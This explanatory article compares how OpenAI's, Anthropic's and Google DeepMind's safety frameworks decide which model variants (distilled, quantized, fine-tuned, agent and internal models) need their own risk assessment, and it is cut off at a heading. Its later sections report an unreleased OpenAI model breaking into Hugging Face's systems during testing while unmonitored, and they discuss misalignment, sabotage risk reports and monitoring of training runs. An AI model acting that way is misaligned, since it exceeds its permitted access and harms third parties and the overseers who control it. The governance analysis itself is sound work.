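# How AI safety frameworks decide which model variants need their own risk assessment

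## What is a model variant, and what does a safety framework assess?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for testing its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and for deciding which safeguards the models need. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks are still largely voluntary, although a few governments have begun to turn parts of them into legal requirements.

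Developers release AI models in families. A family has tiers ranked by size, cost and ability, such as OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Luna. It also has fast and slow settings, versions for particular trades, regular updates, and sometimes a version whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. Any version that differs from another in weights, size, settings, safeguards, tools or access is a variant. A safety framework therefore needs rules for deciding which variants get the complete set of tests and which may rely on a related variant's results, in addition to its rules for testing. These rules for variants often take up no more than a paragraph or a footnote.

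### One model from pretraining to release

A developer building a large language model, M, starts with pretraining. M's weights begin as random numbers, and an algorithm adjusts them over an enormous amount of text so that M gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. The result is called the base model. Most of M's knowledge of chemistry or software flaws comes from this stage, so pretraining largely determines the dangerous ability that every later version starts with. A base model continues text and follows instructions unreliably, which makes it awkward to misuse, but nobody has yet trained it to refuse anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives developers a strong reason to get many products out of one pretraining run.

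During training, the developer saves copies of M, known as checkpoints. Checkpoints have different weights and can differ in ability and in how readily they help with harmful requests. These differences matter even for copies that never leave the company because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes, models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

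The developer then post-trains the base model, which means training it further to turn it into something people can use. To make the instruction-tuned version, the developer trains M on examples of requests with good answers and on ratings of M's own answers. This changes the weights but adds little new knowledge. Users can now get the knowledge M has by simply asking, but this stage usually also includes training to refuse dangerous requests, so misuse can become more or less likely.

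The reasoning version comes from reinforcement learning: M attempts many problems with checkable answers, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the right ones. M learns to write out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. This training changes both the weights and the amount of computation per answer, and it can raise dangerous ability considerably without new pretraining. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. The developer can then offer the reasoning version at several effort settings, all running on identical weights. The model may complete tasks at a high setting that it fails at a low one, so changing the setting can change its dangerous ability.

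The developer also makes a helpful-only version for its own tests, which it never releases to the public. This version is trained to refuse almost nothing. Its weights differ from the release version's, but its underlying ability should be about the same, except that refusals no longer hide it. If this version leaked, misuse would be far easier. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), calls for dangerous-capability tests on a version with a negligible rate of safety refusals, which may have to be a separate variant.

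Much of the rest of the family consists of derived models, which a developer makes from a parent by further training or by compression. Three techniques are common:

- **Fine-tuning** continues the training of existing weights on a smaller, chosen body of data.
- **Distillation** trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the first, the teacher. For each stretch of text an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities for the next word closer to the teacher's. In a simpler form, the student just trains on answers that the teacher wrote.
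- **Quantization** keeps the structure of the model and stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights fills 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding costs some accuracy, often only a little.

M's small tier might be made by distillation, quantization, both, or a separate pretraining run. Each method changes the weights or their precision, and usually the model's size. Dangerous capabilities generally decline, but how much has to be measured, and trained refusals may survive better or worse than skills do. A small tier also costs less to run, so an attacker with a fixed budget gets more attempts.

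A specialised fine-tune, say for biology or computer security, changes the weights again. It can raise ability in exactly the field that the safety framework tracks, and it can weaken refusals. OpenAI's *Safety* news page, for example, lists GPT-6 Cyber, for cybersecurity agents, under 5 November 2026. A developer can also offer a specialised product without new weights, by giving vetted customers the same model with looser filters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a plan of this kind in 2024, in notes that Anthropic (2026) still publishes with its policy's version history. It would check a partner's trustworthiness and purpose to compensate for the adjusted safeguards. Because only safeguards and access change, the model's ability does not change, but the chance of misuse depends on how good the vetting is.

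An agent product places M inside a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, so that M can run code, browse the web and work alone for long stretches. The harness doesn't change M's weights, but it can increase M's dangerous abilities, because a model that can run an attack and correct its mistakes can do more than one that can only describe the attack. Failures also become harder to stop because humans are less involved in each step.

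Last, the developer might publish M's weights. At first, an open-weight release changes only who has access to M, and its abilities stay the same. But the developer cannot recall the weights, and outsiders can more easily remove safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors its use. They can also fine-tune it, which may increase both its abilities and the chance of misuse in ways the developer never sees.

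The glossary of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts checkpoints and versions as the same model if their base capabilities come primarily from the same foundational training run, though new versions still receive some additional testing. By that definition, nearly everything described above is still M. A distilled small tier is harder to classify, because its weights may come from a separate training run while much of its ability comes from the teacher model.

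### From threat model to decision

Companies' frameworks differ in wording and strictness, but they follow roughly the same steps. The first is a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm and how an AI model could help them. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas in which it thinks a model could contribute to harm on that scale: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI speeding up AI research).

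The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes a level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only a basic technical background enough meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021.

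Capability tests come next. Testers can't let a novice build a weapon to see whether the model helps, so they measure proxies. OpenAI's tests cover information needed at five stages of building a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and for each one it sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, slower work can follow, including laboratory studies and attempts by experts to break the model. The findings go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

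How much the tests reveal depends on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, extra reasoning or fine-tuning to draw out the most a model can do. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the policies of twelve companies. It found provisions on elicitation in seven and on how often to test in nine.

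If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer must show that its safeguards are good enough. These may include trained refusals, monitoring that catches malicious users, access only for trusted customers, and security against theft of the weights. Safeguards also vary with the stage of a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, where the main safeguard is a sealed-off computing environment, from use by staff and release to the public. At OpenAI, a Safeguards Report sets out each way the harm could occur and the evidence that a safeguard blocks it. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The public learns the outcome mainly from the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards.

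This procedure distinguishes capability from risk, and the difference is important for variants. Capability tests estimate what the model could do for a determined attacker, while the release decision depends on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Google uses the terms inherent risk and residual risk, and its estimate of residual risk depends on how well the safeguards work, how wide the deployment is, and what other public models already offer. If M is offered both as a monitored service and as a free download, the weights are the same and most of the capability evidence applies to both, but the residual risk may be very different. If M is fine-tuned and its safeguards are unchanged, they may work as well as before, but the capability result the developer used to choose them may no longer hold.

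OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers abilities that open an unprecedented route to it. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Astra was the first model to reach Critical, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even in well-defended targets. OpenAI had already begun to rewrite its framework two weeks earlier, as Constantin (2026) reported for The Next Web in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

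Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels as the capability levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels look similar but are grades of protection. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines an AI Safety Level Standard as a set of technical and operational measures, so a model needs the "ASL-3" measures once it crosses certain thresholds. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that structure, along with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains the ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, but it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety at each threshold and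 no longer bases its recommendations on numbered levels.

### When one result stands for another

A full assessment, meaning the complete set of capability tests and the formal decision that a framework requires, takes time and specialists. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of the tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The written analysis has also grown. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misalignment (the danger that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend) runs from page 17 to past page 80. Safeguards also take computing power to run. Constantin estimates the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing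 power.

But a model family can have many variants. Three tiers with four effort settings each, two levels of safeguards, and a choice between plain chat and an agent harness make 48 combinations, before any updates. Updates come quickly because gains from reasoning let a developer improve a model without a major new training run. Nobody runs laboratory studies on all 48 combinations every few weeks, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives these quick updates as a reason for relying more on automated tests.

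Developers handle this difficulty in several ways. OpenAI presumes that a derived model resembles its parent. It states that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. Google DeepMind first runs a lighter check, comparing a new version with the last one it fully assessed, to decide whether a full assessment is needed. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, cover all publicly deployed models together. The misalignment section of the August report covers all models other than Mythos 5 and one labelled Model 2 in about a page.

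All these methods use a reference model, an already assessed model whose results the developer uses to judge another. The consequences of a mistake depend on whether the reference model is above or below a threshold. If it is above, treating its small sibling as equally dangerous may add expensive safeguards to a harmless product, which is wasteful but safe, provided the sibling has not crossed some further threshold. If it is below, a wrong inference puts a dangerous variant on the market without the protections it needs. OpenAI's presumption about derived models applies to parent models below the threshold. The parent may also be closer to the threshold than its scores suggest, because OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

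## Which deployments does OpenAI's framework cover?

Section 3.2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that has a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing Safeguards Report addresses that threshold's risks. The rule applies to deployments rather than models, so it can cover the same weights twice if OpenAI releases them in two ways. A footnote to the rule contains OpenAI's presumption that a derived model resembles its parent. OpenAI published the current version of the framework, version 2, on 15 April 2025.

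OpenAI commits to running its automated dangerous-capability tests on every covered model before release, but makes no such commitment for other models. Staff therefore have to judge, before running these tests, whether a model might reach a threshold. OpenAI attaches no probability to "plausible", and the thresholds are also vague. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold for biology could mean helping 0.01% of novices to create a threat or helping all of them. A small model might have a plausible chance of helping 0.01% of novices but no chance of helping all of them.

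### Four invented deployments

Suppose OpenAI has rated a model, M, High for biology and below High for cybersecurity and self-improvement. M runs as a chat service, and its Safeguards Report relies on trained refusals and monitoring that catches malicious users. An older model, K, scored far below High in all three areas. OpenAI now wants to release four products.

One deployment is a small chat model distilled from K, a weak model. A model trained to imitate K is unlikely to be much more capable than K in biology or hacking, so the chat model has no plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. The rule therefore does not cover it, regardless of which Safeguards Reports exist.

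OpenAI also wants to offer a quantized copy of M, which is cheaper to run, to the same customers under the same monitoring. The copy is very probably still High for biology, since rounding the weights usually reduces ability only slightly. But M's Safeguards Report already addresses that risk, so on a literal reading the rule does not cover the copy either. This assumes that the copy still refuses the requests M refuses, which OpenAI would need to check even though it has no duty to repeat the biology tests.

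A third plan is to let customers fine-tune M. On launch day, the weights are identical to the ones OpenAI has already tested, and M's ability in biology is still High. But a customer could train the refusals away, so the existing report no longer addresses the risk, and the rule covers this deployment.

Finally, OpenAI has updated M with more training on long programming tasks, and staff notice that the updated model finds software flaws that M missed. The updated model has a plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI wrote M's Safeguards Report for biological misuse. The rule covers the updated model even if its biological risk has not changed.

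Under OpenAI's framework, fewer deployments need a new assessment as the company accumulates Safeguards Reports. Once OpenAI has a good report for High risk in biology, another model with High ability in biology needs a new assessment only if it might reach Critical or if something about its deployment makes the report out of date. This avoids a lot of repeated work, and OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those already in place. However, an error in one report can carry over to every later model that relies on it.

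### The examples OpenAI lists

OpenAI illustrates the rule with four kinds of covered deployment. The first is "every frontier model" that it plans to release externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3. This category is stricter than the general rule because it has no exception for risks that an existing Safeguards Report addresses. But OpenAI does not define "frontier model", so it is unclear whether a small tier or a mid-year update counts as one.

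The framework also covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI staff use. Including internal agents makes sense, since an agent can attack a network or speed up AI research without being released. For other internal models, OpenAI will assess a suitable checkpoint if its forecasts and threat models indicate a possible severe risk during development. Stein-Perlman, who harshly criticizes much of version 2, approves of the wide scope, particularly the inclusion of internal agents.

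The framework also covers significant changes in deployment conditions if they make the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights and adding significant new features. Such a change can undermine either report on its own. A new tool may let the model do more than the Capabilities Report describes, while publishing the weights removes the monitoring that the Safeguards Report relied on.

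The last example is incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". It is hard to apply because OpenAI can find an unexpected gain only by measuring, and the rule does not require dangerous-capability tests until someone has reason to suspect a gain. Product benchmarks or staff experience might provide that reason. They would probably work for cybersecurity, where commercial coding tests overlap with hacking skill, but less well for laboratory work with pathogens, which few customers pay for. Read literally, the word "unexpectedly" also excludes a distilled model from which OpenAI expected a large gain, though the general rule would still cover that model if it could plausibly reach a threshold.

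### Footnote 6

According to the footnote to this last example, models distilled, fine-tuned or quantized from a parent model below High capability "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there are signs of a significant gain in capability.

OpenAI does not define "safety measures". If the phrase means only safeguards, the footnote adds almost nothing, because models below High do not need High safeguards anyway. If it also includes tests, the footnote exempts these models from assessment. The footnote appears under the heading "Testing scope", which favours the broader reading, but OpenAI never expressly exempts these models from testing.

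The presumption is reasonable for most distilled and quantized models, which approximate a model OpenAI has already measured. It is weaker for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can target the skills the framework tracks, but OpenAI treats all three techniques alike. OpenAI also measures the increase in capability over the parent model, even though the distance to the threshold is what matters. Suppose a score of 70 on a hacking test indicates possible High capability, and a parent model scores 68 while its fine-tuned child scores 71. The general rule would cover the child because it has a plausible chance of being High, but the footnote would ordinarily exempt it because three points is not a significant increase.

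A safety margin would reduce this problem. Stein-Perlman notes that capability tests give a lower bound, but a developer needs an upper bound. The developer could get one by adding a conservative allowance for what better elicitation would reveal. OpenAI accepts that its results are lower bounds but mentions no such allowance. Removing the framework's former Low and Medium levels has a similar effect, because Version 2 puts a harmless parent and a parent just short of High in the same class, and the footnote exempts the children of both. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the former levels as a scale that helped people think about the capabilities of different models.

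Models made from a parent rated High or Critical get no presumption in either direction. The footnote suited the models OpenAI had in April 2025, when it stated that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. By August 2026 OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, and it has since rated Astra Critical.

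A child of a High parent could plausibly be High too, so the general rule covers it unless the parent's Safeguards Report still applies. But OpenAI does not state whether the child inherits the parent's rating, what evidence would justify a lower rating, or how staff should check that a report written for one set of weights holds for another.

The exemption's scope is also unclear when the parent has mixed ratings, as M does. If OpenAI fine-tunes M for cybersecurity, where M is below High, the exemption might apply to cybersecurity alone, or M's High rating in biology might rule it out altogether. The first reading is more natural, but the wording allows both. The wording also leaves unclear whether an exempted child, which has never had its own rating, can be the parent of another exempted model.

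### Who decides

A deployment the framework covers first goes through automated tests with preset threshold scores. OpenAI wants these tests to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few missed dangers). The Capabilities Report sent to the Safety Advisory Group also includes anything that affects how to interpret the scores.

The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not and recommend no further action, or ask for a "deep dive", OpenAI's term for the slower laboratory and expert studies. The group does not have to follow the scores, and also considers how sound the tests were and any other evidence. A small tier that scores below every preset mark may receive only the automated tests and the group's review of them.

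The Safety Advisory Group also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, so it settles most of the ambiguities above if someone refers them to it. OpenAI does not say who makes the first judgment, and it does not require a record when they judge a model to be clearly outside the rule.

The group's independence is limited. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Leadership can also decide without the group, although the board of directors may reverse the decision. Stein-Perlman expects that leadership would prevail over any objection from the group or the board. OpenAI states in Version 2 that the group cannot "filibuster", which supports the expectation about the group.

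The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which worked beneath the group and assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate areas. This division may make it harder to notice when training for one purpose raises a model's ability in another area, as in the invented update to M.

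### What the public learns

OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", a term it doesn't define. It will describe the scope of testing, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond the High capability threshold, OpenAI will also publish information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this information.

When OpenAI announced version 2, it worded the promise differently, saying it would publish its findings "with each frontier model release". Its past examples included o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and two agent products, Operator and deep research, so it had been publishing results for small tiers and new harnesses as well as for flagships. The day before the announcement, however, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. More recently, it has documented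 quite modest releases. Its safety news page for October 2026 lists an update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and an addendum to Astra's system card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra.

These publications go further than the wording clearly requires. OpenAI has no duty to disclose when it leaves a derived model unassessed, so outsiders cannot count how often it relies on footnote 6. Employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but if a case never reaches the group, there may be nothing to summarise. Stein-Perlman considers OpenAI's disclosures about its tests inadequate and notes that outside evaluation happens only when OpenAI decides a deployment warrants it. OpenAI has apparently not replied publicly to these criticisms.

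### The 2023 trigger

The first version of the framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had a broader rule. OpenAI committed to testing as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Effective compute usually means the amount of computation in training, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the training method, A. On that definition, OpenAI would owe a new test when

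(C_new × A_new) / (C_old × A_old) > 2.

A run with 1.5 times the computation and a method 1.4 times as efficient has 2.1 times the effective compute, which is enough for a new round of tests. If effective compute grows sixteenfold during a training run, it doubles four times, so there are about four rounds of tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised this interval in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* because Anthropic had committed only to a check at every fourfold increase, which would give two rounds over the same growth.

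The beta framework's computation trigger, a doubling, would catch few derived models. Fine-tuning might add 1% to the parent model's computation, and training a small student model might take a tenth of it, so neither would come near the threshold even if it greatly changed a dangerous skill. Only OpenAI's broader promise to catch any non-trivial change could cover these models. That promise did not exempt distilled or fine-tuned models, or risks that an earlier report had addressed, so the beta as written covered more variants than version 2 does.

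In the beta framework, OpenAI also promised to test model versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse and to have independent third parties audit its results. According to Stein-Perlman, it ignored both commitments.

Version 2 has no computation trigger, and OpenAI does not mention the removal in its list of twelve key changes. OpenAI probably removed the trigger because computation had become a poorer guide to ability. It observes in the same document that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. But the old trigger was easier to check, because staff could estimate whether effective compute had doubled and another team could verify the arithmetic. Under version 2, they have no comparable way to check whether a model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold.

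### The revision announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds in the existing document, most of which dates back to 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, adds that OpenAI was introducing safeguards earlier in development and applying tougher ones when it scaled up post-training. If the new framework takes the same approach, it will probably cover unreleased models more fully than version 2, which covers them mainly through significant internal agents and selected checkpoints.

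OpenAI does not appear to have published that new framework by early December 2026. In May, when it issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra under the existing framework and linked to the version 2 announcement, in which it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's safety posts from 7 October to 9 November include no new framework. Section 3.2 and footnote 6 of version 2 therefore still apply.

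OpenAI has adopted a narrower rule for when monitoring is required. Constantin reports that the company now requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. A comparison with a named model is more concrete than a "plausible chance", but staff still have to estimate how capable a model is during training. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because the company had underestimated its capabilities, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

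## When do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others require a new assessment?

Anthropic started with a fixed testing schedule, whereas OpenAI's staff have to judge whether a deployment could plausibly reach a capability threshold. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test them every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic kept a looser form of this schedule until February 2026, when it rewrote the policy around periodic reports that cover all its models together. Google DeepMind also began with fixed intervals and later dropped them.

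### Effective compute

A developer can count the computation in a training run, but it has to estimate how much its training methods have improved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) therefore defines effective compute by performance. A K-fold increase is the improvement on relevant tasks that the baseline model would have gained from K times as much training computation.

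Suppose that, with the old training method, each doubling of computation adds 4 points to a model's average score on a set of coding and science tests. The last fully assessed model scored 50, and a new one scores 60. The old method would have needed 10/4 = 2.5 doublings to gain those 10 points, so

K = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7.

The new model exceeds the fourfold threshold and needs a full assessment, even if Anthropic used only twice as much computation to train it. In that case, better methods account for the remaining factor of about 2.8. A model that scored 57 would have K ≈ 3.4, which is below the threshold.

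In 2023 Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a safety buffer. It set the threshold for its tests below the level of ability it considered dangerous, and aimed for a gap such that reaching the dangerous level would take six times as much effective compute as reaching the threshold. A model that fell just short of the threshold in one round of tests could have almost four times the threshold's effective compute by the next round. With a sixfold gap, it would still be below the dangerous level, and its effective compute could grow by a further factor of 1.5 while the tests ran.

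The buffer was hard to put into practice. Anthropic acknowledged a year later that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold gap. It dropped the figure in version 2 of the policy (October 2024) because the science of testing could not yet support such a precise number.

Version 1 also dealt with derived models, but only indirectly. Anthropic put a model in the more dangerous class if it already had a dangerous ability or could gain one through post-training that cost less than 1% of the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testers had to consider what anyone could make from it for under $1 million. The original model's assessment was therefore supposed to cover cheaply derived models in advance. This principle is sound, but it only works if the testers are at least as good at fine-tuning as the people who later build on the model.

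Anthropic used reference models from the start. For the earlier biology tests described in version 1, it tested "a model similar to Claude 2" rather than Claude 2 itself.

### "Notably more capable"

In version 2, Anthropic used a preliminary test to decide whether a model needed a full assessment, which it called a comprehensive assessment. A model needed one if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have one. This meant that its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, as measured by automated tests in risky areas, or that six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

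Unlike OpenAI's footnote, this rule applied the same comparison whether a model was distilled, fine-tuned or trained from scratch. Most small models would be exempt because they are weaker than the flagship.

The rule was weaker for specialised models. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using a weighted mix of datasets, but admitted that it had no metric for improvements made after pretraining, so it used elapsed time instead. Suppose Anthropic had fully assessed a model on 1 January and fine-tuned it for virology in February. The fine-tuning might hardly change the model's average score across coding and science, in which case the fourfold trigger would not apply. The six-month trigger would apply on 1 July, when the virology model could already have been on sale for five months without a required full assessment. Anthropic aimed to finish its testing and make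 a decision within about a month of a trigger.

During those months, the safeguard was the January assessment. Anthropic had to show that its model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training, and to forecast how much test results would improve before the next round. It included some headroom in case a customer fine-tuned the model or a thief modified it, but noted that these effects were very difficult to estimate. The headroom allowed for techniques available to a moderately resourced group. Anthropic's own specialists, with private data and more computing power, might well improve the model by more than that.

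Version 2 was stricter once a full assessment had begun. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Uncertainty therefore led to more safeguards, whereas under OpenAI's footnote 6 it ordinarily does not.

### Six months, "routinely"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more comprehensive tests and better methods. The longer interval is a reasonable tradeoff if models improve slowly between rounds of testing, but it is riskier the faster they improve.

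One critic of the new rule objected that Anthropic had promised to run preliminary tests "routinely" without defining the word, so the six-month trigger would take effect only when someone checked. The critic wanted a plain commitment to a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update replied that the policy already contained that commitment, and found the objection contradictory.

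Another participant offered a better defence. The 2023 policy seemed to require Anthropic to finish each round within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take. The new version instead set when a round should start. This participant accepted that "routinely" left even the starting date open, but thought this was a drafting mistake. The critic agreed that Anthropic surely intended to wait no more than six months, but still wanted a commitment that outsiders could cite when comparing companies.

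The critic read version 2 correctly. Anthropic could have started a full assessment in the eighth month without clearly breaking a written promise, as long as it had not checked earlier. The critic's more important point was that, as models approach dangerous levels, testing some model within the past six months is a poor substitute for testing the final model before release. But requiring tests before release would delay products and tempt companies to rush the tests.

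By early 2026, Anthropic was also comparing new models with a named reference model. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic said it had become increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. It published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 in February, two weeks before it replaced the whole policy.

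### Risk Reports

Version 3 relies on Risk Reports rather than an effective-compute trigger for tests. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, each on a set of models. For each model in the set, Anthropic must document its tests of capability and alignment, the results, and the safeguards in place. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) confirmed that the company also publishes a system card with each model release.

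Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, including small tiers and fine-tuned products, without a separate trigger. They also cover an internal model if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier Risk Report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

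Two kinds of model require a separate analysis between reports:

- **A public model** requires one if Anthropic determines that it is significantly more capable than all the models whose risks the company has already analysed in public. The analysis is due when Anthropic deploys the model.
- **An internal model** requires one if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of all the models already analysed. The analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic's determination.

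In both cases, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the model's relevant risks, for example how its abilities and tendencies change earlier conclusions. The policy doesn't list tests that the company must run first. The trigger now determines when Anthropic must publish, rather than when staff must test. Staff would still need some test results to judge that a model is significantly more capable. The old fourfold mark was difficult to measure, but it gave them a specific figure to debate. Anthropic no longer states how large a gain is significant.

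The 30 days for an internal model start on the date of the determination. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination, so staff could use the model for months before the 30 days start. Version 3.4 also covers internal models only once they are "internally deployed", a term it doesn't define. Version 1 required tests during training, so it could cover a checkpoint that nobody was using yet.

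Anthropic has narrowed these rules since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which covered an internal model if it posed significant additional risk under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for biological and chemical weapons. By version 3.4, only the thresholds for misalignment and automated research counted. If Anthropic made an internal model exceptionally good at designing pathogens, version 3.0 would have covered it, but version 3.4 might not. Anthropic may have reasoned that its own staff are unlikely to build biological weapons, but thieves could still steal the model's weights.

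Anthropic has also changed which models it compares a new public model with. In version 3.0, it used those in the latest Risk Report. It now uses every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in a system card. This avoids repeating recent work, but the standard of comparison can rise with each release instead of staying fixed until the next report.

### How the reports have covered new models

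Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report made claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, which examined whether that model's autonomous actions could contribute to serious harm.

METR did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. If the evidence for Opus 4.6 was weak, the conclusion for older and smaller models needed other support, such as a clear gap in ability.

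The August report did not need to cover Opus 5, which came out after the report's coverage date of 15 July (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*). Anthropic published the report on 14 August, using the full 30 days that version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, allows between the coverage date and publication. It had introduced this gap so that staff could write a thorough report without adding last-minute changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

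An individual model can go much longer without a Risk Report. If Anthropic released a model on 16 July, the August report could leave it out, and the next might not appear until mid-February 2027, seven months after the release, unless Anthropic judged the model significantly more capable than its predecessors. In the meantime, the public would have the model's system card.

The August report also covered Model 2, an internal Anthropic model. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company describes it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests without intending to release. A policy limited to public products would not have covered Model 2, even though Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and agentic work.

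A word like "significantly" is also hard to apply to Model 2. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic considered it better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others, and "overall slightly more capable". But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mowshowitz reports 62.8% for Model 2, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Model 2 was therefore a small step in overall ability but a large one in the skill most relevant to automated research. Anthropic's rule for internal models suits such a case better than its rule for public models, because the internal rule compares specific risks rather than general capability.

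### A threshold without a model

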